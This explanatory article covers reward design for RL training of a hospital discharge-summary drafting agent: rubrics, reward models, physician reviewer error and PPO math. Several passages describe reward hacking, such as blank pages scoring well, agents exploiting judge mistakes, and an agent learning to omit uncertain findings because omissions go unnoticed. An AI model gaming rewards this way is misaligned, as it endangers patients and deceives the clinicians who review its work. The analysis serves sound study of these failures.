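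Regression and Bradley–Terry models also have exchange rates, but reviewers set them unintentionally. When the ward physician rated both drafts 5, she let A's tidy layout offset two errors she hadn't noticed. With a rubric, the hospital can at least see the exchange rate and debate it.

*ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains an agent in simulated consultations, gives communication a weight of 1/9 in its clinical score and subtracts separate penalties for safety failures. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) rewards only claim recall (how much of the relevant information the note includes) and claim precision (how much of what it includes is correct), so it doesn't have to weigh style against accuracy. Leaving style out is safer, but the agent would not learn from such a reward to put its paragraphs in a sensible order.

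To penalise undesirable properties, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives them negative weights and awards points for avoiding them. A blank page would get all of those points because it contains no errors. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a method for hospital decision support, instead subtracts points for undesirable properties, divides the result by the total of the positive points, and sets anything below zero to zero. A blank page then scores zero, but once a bad draft has reached zero, further errors don't lower its score.

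The judge also has to assess each criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model often used for this job, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and gave undeserved credit on 10.3%. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. Wrongly crediting Draft A for the nodule would raise its score from 0.49 to 0.74 and nearly eliminate Draft B's lead. An agent can also learn to exploit such mistakes.

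The hospital doesn't need a language model for some criteria. Ordinary software could compare a structured medication list with the discharge orders. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes research in which automatic checks for questions with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended ones, worked better than either alone.

### The case for rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*

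Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. For each question, language models used a reference answer to write a rubric, which had 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini then judged 16 attempts at each question to provide the rewards for a policy-gradient method.

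The researchers tried two ways of using the rubrics. One was the weighted sum. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric, weighed the criteria itself, and gave a single score from 1 to 10. This holistic version did best. Compared with training on a judge's 1–10 score without a rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

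The comparison also somewhat favoured rubrics, because they contained information from the reference answers, while the baseline judge saw only the question and the attempt. When the judge without a rubric could read the reference answer, the rubric's advantage was small. A further experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps to separate the effect of using a rubric from the effect of having information from the reference answer.

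| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric helped by about eight points even when the model that wrote it had no reference answer, which is good evidence that breaking a judgement into parts is useful in itself. Human-written rubrics did no better than those a model derived from reference answers, so experts might make better use of their time by writing a few good answers than by writing long lists of criteria.

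But HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which favours an agent trained on rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini provided both the training rewards and the final grades, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have correct answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

Removing the importance labels did not lower the score, which rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic for Drafts A and B. Perhaps answers that met the essential criteria usually met the others too, or the wording of the criteria made their importance obvious. Weights matter most when the more accurate answers are less polished, which may not have happened very often with short medical answers.

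For the hospital, the most useful finding may be that rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as "the response is concise". A discharge summary would need criteria drawn from the patient's chart. If the model writing the rubric missed the nodule, the agent would not be rewarded for mentioning it.

### How well reward models predict expert judgement

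In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built a reward model from 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had revised. They ranked each revision above its original, and both had quality scores from 1 to 10, so they could train on comparisons and scores together. Assuming that every edit is an improvement would be risky for discharge summaries, because some edits are ungrounded.

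Training on both scores and comparisons worked best here too. The combined model chose the better text 74.3% of the time on average across five datasets, compared with 73.4% for scores alone and 67.7% for comparisons alone. One dataset, which pairs human-written texts with AI-written ones, inflates that average. The model got 99.8% on it, but an ordinary AI-text detector got 100%. Without that dataset, the average is about 68%.

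The team then had nine professional writers rank first drafts and AI revisions of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. The reward model's scores matched their preferences on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% of pairs where the two scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 80% when the scores differed by more than three points.

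Larger gaps are therefore more trustworthy, though policy gradients also use the small ones. The 72.2% is close to the Bradley–Terry model's 73% only by coincidence, because these gaps are in points on a 1–10 scale and the 72.2% covers every gap above one point.

Reward models can do much worse on pure style. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, after screening out factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors and large differences in length. Four sequence-based reward models, which read a text and output a number directly, picked the text that experts preferred only 52.7% of the time. A model that reasons in text before choosing reached 81.8%.

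That contrast is less reliable than it looks. The 81.8% is the best model's score on English alone, and the same model scored 73.3% on Chinese. Across both languages, the three reasoning models averaged about 65%. Nvidia had developed one of the four sequence-based models to score mathematical answers, so it was unlikely to judge poetry well. Two of those four have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error.

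Functional documents such as reports, minutes and proposals are closest to a drafting agent's work. On the English ones, the sequence-based models averaged 54% and the reasoning models 72%.

Training a reward model on relevant judgements may matter as much as having it reason. In *UniCreative* (2026), a reasoning model agreed with human preferences in creative writing 80.7% of the time, but the best models without written reasoning reached about 78%. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested how well reward models judge whether texts meet detailed writing requirements. A model trained for the task had a correlation of 94.6 out of 100 with the reference rankings, close to the human annotators' 95.7, while two general-purpose reward models scored 75.4 and 82.5. The hospital should therefore test any reward model on its own physicians' judgements of discharge summaries before training an agent on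 it, whatever the model's score on a public benchmark.

If a reward model explains its choice, a physician can check the explanation, but the explanation may be wrong even when the choice is right. A model choosing between two drafts can pick Draft B because it is shorter, and ordinary training will reward it as if it had found the lisinopril. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *EnGRICH* by using 12,000 examples with human critiques to teach a second model which points a good explanation should cover. The reward model then gets extra reward for covering those points correctly, but only if it also picks the right answer. They report better results than earlier methods on seven benchmarks. This is a reason for a hospital to have physicians write down why they preferred a draft, at least for a sample of their choices.

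## Measuring reviewer error and its effect on the reward

A reward model can predict physicians' judgements well and still steer the agent wrongly, because physicians make mistakes. Training an agent on approval can make these mistakes more frequent, but physicians also make many when reviewing drafts from agents without such training. The damage depends largely on whether different physicians make the same mistakes.

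A physician who clicks on the wrong draft at the end of a shift makes a random error. Her colleagues probably won't repeat it, so such errors mostly cancel out across many judgements. But if most of the physicians skip the medication list because it looks familiar, they share a bias that pushes the reward in the same direction every time.

### How random errors shrink a reward gap

Take a pair of drafts with a true reward gap of 1.0, so that 73% of physicians prefer the better one. Suppose slips reverse 20% of the recorded choices, whichever draft the physician meant to pick. The better draft keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of the other draft's:

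$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269 = 0.639.$$

The data now show a 64% preference, and the Bradley–Terry model converts that into a gap of $\ln(0.639/0.361)$, or about 0.57. If the true preference is $p$ and slips reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the choices, the recorded preference is

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With 20% of choices reversed, the formula gives these results:

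| True gap | True preference | Recorded preference | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |

The better draft still gets the higher reward whenever reviewers' mistakes reverse fewer than half of their choices. But these mistakes shrink large differences in reward more than small ones. A dangerous error that should lower the reward three times as much as an untidy layout lowers it only about twice as much.

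A hospital that knew its physicians' error rate could build this formula into the reward model and recover the gap of 1.0. It could estimate the rate by showing a physician some pairs twice, a few weeks apart. If her preferences are stable and she slips 20% of the time, her answers will conflict on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. Datasets often lack these repeats. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) could not separate physicians' settled views from momentary lapses, because no physician had graded the same case twice.

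Researchers usually simulate reviewer error by swapping the labels on a random share of pairs, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) did this to HH-RLHF, a public set of chatbot comparisons, and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the result. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved with about 16% of the labels swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a gap of 1.0 will halve at about 23%.

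The standard test of a reward model barely detected the damage, since swapping 10% of the labels lowered the share of pairs the model got right by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers. A model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. It also favoured longer answers, although its training labels were pure noise.

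Real mistakes are probably spread unevenly across pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous requests. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward became almost useless, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. A simulation with evenly spread errors may therefore make a reward model look more robust than it is.

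These experiments also started from imperfect labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the HH-RLHF labels are noisy, and Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The exact thresholds may not apply to a hospital's data.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

Suppose each physician's rating of Draft A is its true quality, plus a shared bias $b$, plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $n$ physicians rate it independently, the expected squared error of their average is

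$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $b$ and $\sigma$ both equal to one point, a single rating has an expected squared error of 2. Averaging four ratings reduces it to 1.25, and averaging 100 reduces it to 1.01. The second term is then almost zero, but the average is still about a point too high. Buying more ratings would make the hospital more confident in that average without removing the bias.

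A bias that raises every draft's score by the same amount is harmless because the drafts stay in the same order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by shifting ratings systematically, and the resulting reward models did about as well on two benchmarks as those trained on unshifted ratings. Random errors lowered performance, with RewardBench accuracy falling from 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were corrupted to 72.2% when three-quarters were.

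The harmful biases favour some drafts over others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two that affect preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Measuring agreement between reviewers won't expose either bias. If every physician overlooks the lisinopril in Draft A, they will agree completely.

### When psychiatrists apply different standards

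Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because two reviewers can disagree without either making a mistake. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Four language models wrote 360 responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, the psychiatrists separately rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

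The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

The rater term measures how much stricter some psychiatrists are than others overall. The residual contains everything else, such as lapses and differences of opinion about particular responses. An ICC of 1 would mean the psychiatrists always gave identical ratings, and a common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

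Every factor fell below that threshold. ICCs ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which covers how clearly a response explains the AI's limitations. Only about 9% of the variation in the ratings on this last factor came from the responses.

Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC for that factor to 0.223. The standard formula for the ICC of an average of $k$ raters is $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the ICC for one rater. By that formula, the average would need 16 psychiatrists to reach 0.60, the usual threshold for good reliability.

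Interviews helped explain the disagreement. One psychiatrist had given 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, reserving high marks for responses that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies, which neither averaging nor discussion can resolve.

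That seems right for boundaries. It is harder to tell for the other factors because each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study could not measure how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each philosophy is.

A hospital could still settle the disagreement about disclaimers by adopting a rule. Even psychiatrists who disliked the rule could apply it consistently, although their ratings would then measure compliance with hospital policy. Averaging their ratings without such a rule also sets a policy, but one that none of them chose.

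Discharge notes contain more facts that a reviewer can check, but physicians may still disagree about accuracy. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, three emergency physicians rated notes without knowing which ones the AI had drafted. The ICC for their averaged ratings was 0.62 for conciseness and 0.39 for correctness. Most notes scored highly for correctness, so they varied little in actual correctness, which lowers the ICC. A hospital with a fairly good agent will have the same problem.

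### Errors that physicians let through

Physicians can also miss indisputable errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

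Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. The false approval rate, the share of drafts with a material error that reviewers accept, was therefore about 67%.

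These figures also show that a physician who edits a draft hasn't necessarily checked it for errors. At least 13 physicians failed to fix each error, but at most nine sent that draft unedited. So for each error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in.

One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts. Biro and colleagues also suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, some physicians admitted to trusting their AI scribe more than they should. One assumed the scribe accurately recorded visits in languages the physician didn't speak.

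Every message in the study by Biro and colleagues came with a draft, so we can't tell how many physicians would have missed the blood clot without one. The sample is also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Clinicians may also be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they did use before sending them.

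Human review worked better in other studies. It removed most of the clinically significant errors from the speech-recognition notes that *For the record* describes, and five of the six emergency physicians deleted the splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Those six physicians spent a median of only 32 seconds on each AI-assisted note. Their edits raised the notes' conciseness rating from 3.98 to 4.23 out of 5, but the correctness rating fell from 4.45 to 4.38. That small drop may be noise, because the raters agreed little on correctness.

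The type of error probably explains much of the difference between these studies. A physician can see an invented splint on the page and question it, but the replies about the blood clot and the sick child could look reasonable to anyone who wasn't already thinking of the more serious diagnosis.

A false approval rate of 67% could wipe out the penalty for Draft A's errors. Suppose two-thirds of physicians miss the errors, and 73% of those who miss them prefer Draft A for its layout. Of the third who notice the errors, only 5% choose Draft A. Draft A then wins 50% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives the two drafts the same score. If every physician had noticed the errors, Draft B would have scored 2.9 higher.

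### Why omissions are harder to see

Nothing on the page reveals an omission, so a physician can catch one only by already knowing what belongs in the summary or by checking the chart. Omissions are also common. Rates reported in *For the record* suggest that AI scribes leave out 3.45% of the sentences in a transcript, while 1.47% of the sentences in their notes are invented. Reviewers classed only 16.7% of the omissions as major, compared with 44% of the inventions.

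Physicians can find more omissions when asked about them directly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 physicians about notes from their own clinic visits, asking whether the AI draft had left out anything they would have included. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of 356 notes and invented content in 11.5%. The survey took a median of 38 seconds per note, so a hospital could use something similar.

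These physicians had conducted the visits themselves, usually earlier the same day, which gave them an advantage. A ward physician who signs a summary of a six-day stay may never have seen the scan report. Even so, the 18% could be too low, because the physicians could report only the omissions they remembered or recognised.

If reviewers catch inventions more often than omissions, the agent will lose more reward for getting a finding wrong than for leaving it out. When a finding is uncertain or complicated, the agent can then get a higher reward by omitting it than by trying to describe it.

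### Reinforcement learning on faulty labels

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, measured how wrong labels affect a trained model. They used MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores from patients' notes. The faulty labels came from an automated pipeline, not from reviewers. GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note, and scripts calculated the score. In one case GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and one script double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

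The researchers had another language model recalculate each score five times and generally kept the new answer if at least four attempts agreed. By this method, at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong, or belonged to questions that the notes couldn't answer. Physicians worked out the answers themselves for 50 cases where the old and new labels differed most. Their answers agreed with the new labels in 37 cases and with the old ones in 10.

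The team then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases using GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones.

| Test | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| 887 cases, graded against the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| 50 cases, graded against physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |

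The larger test is biased towards the second copy, because the same process produced that copy's training labels and the test answers. The physicians' answers are a fairer standard, but Ye and colleagues chose those 50 cases for their large disagreements, so results on them exaggerate the average effect. Both tests still show a difference in the same direction, and only the labels differed between the two copies.

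Both copies started at 28% on the 50 physician-labelled cases. The copy trained on the faulty labels gained about ten percentage points, while the other gained 24. A hospital could therefore see its agent improving and not realise how much its faulty labels were limiting the improvement.

A script that counts something twice makes the same mistake every time rather than slipping at random, and a model can learn to copy that mistake. This might explain some of the damage. The researchers did not train a third copy with the same number of random errors, so the experiment can't show whether repeated errors do more harm than random ones.

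### Which remedies work for which errors

Repeated ratings reduce random errors. If each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of choosing the wrong draft, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But majority voting increases the error rate when most reviewers miss the same problem. The table compares the two cases, using a 65% miss rate for the second, similar to the lowest in the study by Biro and colleagues.

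| Reviewers | Majority chooses the wrong draft (20% error rate) | Majority misses the error (65% miss rate) | Everyone misses the error (65% miss rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 10% | 72% | 27% |
| 5 | 6% | 76% | 12% |

For factual errors, the hospital should therefore investigate any problem that even one reviewer reports. The figures in the last column are optimistic because they assume reviewers miss errors independently. If one physician misses an error in Draft A because the medication list looks familiar, the next physician will probably miss it too.

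Some reports will be false alarms, so someone has to adjudicate by checking disputed judgements and deciding who is right. This is much quicker than searching a whole chart for errors. It works when the chart contains the answer, but not when reviewers disagree about philosophy, as the psychiatrists did. Ye and colleagues saved their physicians' time by sending them the cases where the two sets of labels differed most. A hospital that selected drafts by reviewer disagreement would never check one where every reviewer had missed the same error, so it should also check some drafts at random.

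Models of reviewer severity, such as the standardised scores in the previous section, correct for strict and lenient reviewers. They would work poorly for the psychiatrist who gave 332 responses a 2. Subtracting that psychiatrist's average would remove the judgement that nearly every response was inadequate, and dividing by the small spread in the scores would make the few exceptions extreme. Severity can also change over time, so the hospital would have to keep re-estimating it.

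Other methods estimate how reliable each reviewer is. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. If an annotator has reliability $\beta$ and there are $K$ possible labels, the probability of label $y$ is

$$\beta\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}.$$

With two drafts to choose from and $\beta = 0.6$, this is equivalent to reversing 20% of the choices, so a true preference of 73% again becomes 64%. Training estimates $\beta$ for each annotator along with the model's weights, so labels from unreliable annotators count for less. On three text-classification datasets with annotators of mixed quality, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points.

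Ghiasvand and colleagues tested their method on crowd workers' labels and simulated ones, not on experts' reviews of long drafts. The method can work when most annotators guess at random, because random guesses don't form a consistent pattern. But a shared bias does form one, so if nine physicians miss the lisinopril and a tenth keeps rejecting drafts because of it, the tenth may look like the unreliable one. The hospital should read the dissenters' reasons before giving their judgements less weight.

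Written reasons aren't completely reliable either. Wu asked 50 people online to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Physicians judging discharge summaries might notice more often. Still, a reason that points to a line in the chart is safer, because someone else can check it.

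Giving reviewers more time should help if they miss errors because they are rushing, but the evidence is indirect. The nurse practitioners in Jeong and colleagues' study often disagreed even at 20 minutes per comparison, and at that pace 5,000 comparisons would take almost 1,700 hours. A more practical approach would be to review a random sample slowly and estimate from it what the five-minute reviews miss. Planting known errors in some drafts would also show whether the extra time reduces false approvals.

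Showing the sources beside the draft makes checking faster. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking and grounding in retrieved sources to counter people's preference for fluent wrong answers. If each line of the medication list linked to the discharge orders, the ward physician could see in seconds that the team had stopped the lisinopril. The links wouldn't help her find the nodule, because Draft A doesn't mention it. To catch that omission, the software would have to search the chart for findings and recommendations that the draft leaves out and list them.

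## Updating the drafting agent with PPO

Once the hospital has a reward, which may contain errors, it can start training the agent. PPO trains in rounds, each with a new batch of drafts. Much of the method serves to limit how far the agent changes within a round and how far it moves from where it started.

Besides the agent and the reward model, a run needs two more models. One is the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the agent from before the run. The other is a value model, which reads a partly written draft and predicts how much reward is still to come. Stiennon and colleagues made their agent, reward model and value model the same size, which helps explain why PPO needs so much memory.

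### Scoring drafts and subtracting the KL penalty

The agent writes its drafts by sampling from its current policy. The reward model gives each finished draft a score $r(x,y)$, and the software subtracts the KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm is positive when the agent has become more likely to write draft $y$ than it was at the start. Its average over the agent's drafts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

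In the earlier two-draft example, the agent began with a 50% chance of writing each draft, and after ten updates it wrote Draft A 92% of the time. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. Draft A's penalty is 0.5 × ln(0.92/0.50) = 0.30, so its reward drops from 6 to 5.70. Draft B has become rarer, so its penalty is negative and its reward rises from 5 to 5.92. The next update would therefore make Draft B more likely. Updates stop favouring either draft when the agent writes Draft A 88% of the time, because both then have a net reward of 5.72.

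Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the agent from writing the same thing every time, and it keeps the drafts similar to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are less reliable for drafts unlike any that physicians have judged.

A draft's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the KL penalty is a sum of one term per token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that penalising each token is equivalent to penalising the whole text, provided later tokens count as much as earlier ones.

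### Estimating the advantage with a value model

A score of 6 is good only if the agent usually scores lower on that kind of chart. PPO therefore updates the agent according to the advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the value model's prediction.

PPO calculates an advantage for every token. Let $s_t$ be the chart plus the draft as it stands before token $t$, $V(s_t)$ the value model's prediction at that point, and $r_t$ the reward on token $t$. For most tokens, $r_t$ is only the KL charge. The last token also receives the reward model's score. The change in prospects at token $t$ is

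$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the advantage adds up this change and the later ones, with decreasing weight:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less when it is below 1. Stiennon and colleagues set it to 1, so the score at the end of a summary counted in full at the first word. The other factor, $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the advantage is the change across one token. When both factors are 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and the advantage is the total reward from token $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$.

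The value model learns during the run by reducing the squared error of its predictions. Stiennon and colleagues started it as a copy of the reward model. They kept its weights separate from the agent's because updates to the value model could otherwise have damaged the agent early in training.

### Clipping the update

Generating drafts is slow, so PPO makes several passes over each batch. After the first weight change, the agent is no longer quite the one that wrote the drafts. PPO tracks the difference with a probability ratio for each token $y_t$,

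$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. The ratio starts at 1. Training then tries to increase the clipped objective

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a ratio of 1.4 becomes 1.2.

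Suppose a token's ratio has reached 1.4 and its advantage is +2. The unclipped term is 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective takes the smaller, 2.4. Raising the ratio further would leave it at 2.4, so this token's term contributes no gradient that would make the token more probable.

If the advantage is −2, the two terms are −2.8 and −2.4, and the smaller is −2.8. The agent has become 40% more likely to write a token that did worse than expected, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the same weights. The clip has no effect here, so training keeps lowering the token's probability.

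When the passes are finished, the updated agent becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a new batch, and the round begins again.

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks. They used a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without any limit on the update, the average was −0.39 because one task went very badly. A clip range of 0.1 gave 0.76, 0.2 gave 0.82 and 0.3 gave 0.70. Penalising the KL divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping gave at most 0.74. These experiments trained small networks to control simulated bodies, so they are weak evidence about which clip range suits an agent that drafts discharge summaries.

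Clipping is also a weak limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clipping removes the incentive to leave the range but does not prevent the model from leaving it. The range resets with each batch, so a word whose probability rises 20% in each of 20 batches ends up 38 times as likely. Only the KL penalty restrains the total change.

### How a KL penalty amplifies small differences in reward

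The balance at 88% in the two-draft example follows from a general formula. Take one chart and suppose training has made the average penalised reward as high as possible. Every draft must then have the same net reward, because otherwise the agent could do better by shifting a little probability from a lower one to a higher one. So for some constant $c$,

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = c.$$

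Rearranging gives $\log \pi^* = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta - c/\beta$, and taking the exponential of both sides gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best possible agent multiplies the starting agent's probability for each draft by $e$ raised to the power of the draft's reward divided by $\beta$. $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists and control theorists knew this form long before language-model researchers rediscovered it.

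For any two drafts, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

The reward gap is divided by $\beta$ in the exponent, so a small $\beta$ can turn reviewers' slight preference for one draft into a near certainty that the agent writes it. Suppose the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry model and the agent starts out equally likely to write either of two drafts. The table shows how often the optimal agent would write the one that more reviewers prefer.

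| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | 51% of reviewers prefer it (gap 0.04) | 73% of reviewers prefer it (gap 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 60% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 98% | almost 100% |

With $\beta$ at 1, the agent's drafts reflect the split among reviewers. With $\beta$ at 0.01, if 51% of reviewers favoured closing advice, the agent would include it in 98% of summaries. A small $\beta$ also makes reviewers' random slips matter less. Slips on 20% of choices shrink a reward gap of 1.0 between two drafts to 0.57, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 the agent would still write the favoured draft 99.7% of the time. This helps when the favoured draft is the accurate one, but does harm when reviewers share a blind spot.

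The penalty also does not reliably keep out strange drafts. Suppose the starting agent writes a certain kind of draft once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1.4 points above everything else. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of that kind of draft increase by a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so the optimal agent writes it about 55% of the time.

Real runs usually stop short of this optimum. Calculating $Z(x)$ exactly would require listing every possible draft, which no one can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one way of approximating the solution from samples. An agent that never writes the one-in-a-million draft never learns how well it scores. But longer training and larger batches bring the agent closer to the optimum, so the table shows the result that a run approaches.

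The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. If the hospital switched from a 0–1 rubric to a seven-point rating and kept the old coefficient, it would inadvertently make the penalty considerably weaker relative to the reward.

### One score for a long document

Draft A's reward of 6 isn't enough to tell which of its 300 words were responsible for the score. This is the credit assignment problem, and in principle the value model helps with it. Suppose the value model's predictions change as follows while the agent writes Draft A. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table ignores the KL penalty, sets $\gamma$ to 1 and treats each part of the draft as a single token.

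| Part of Draft A | Prediction before | Prediction or score after | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, diagnosis, antibiotics | 5.5 | 5.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Medication list, with lisinopril | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Closing advice | 5.8 | 6.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

When $\lambda$ is 1, the wrong medication list gets credit for the advice that follows it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes that credit but makes the estimate depend entirely on the value model's predictions. The list doesn't get a negative advantage at either setting, because the value model learned to predict the reward model's scores, and those scores don't penalize the error.

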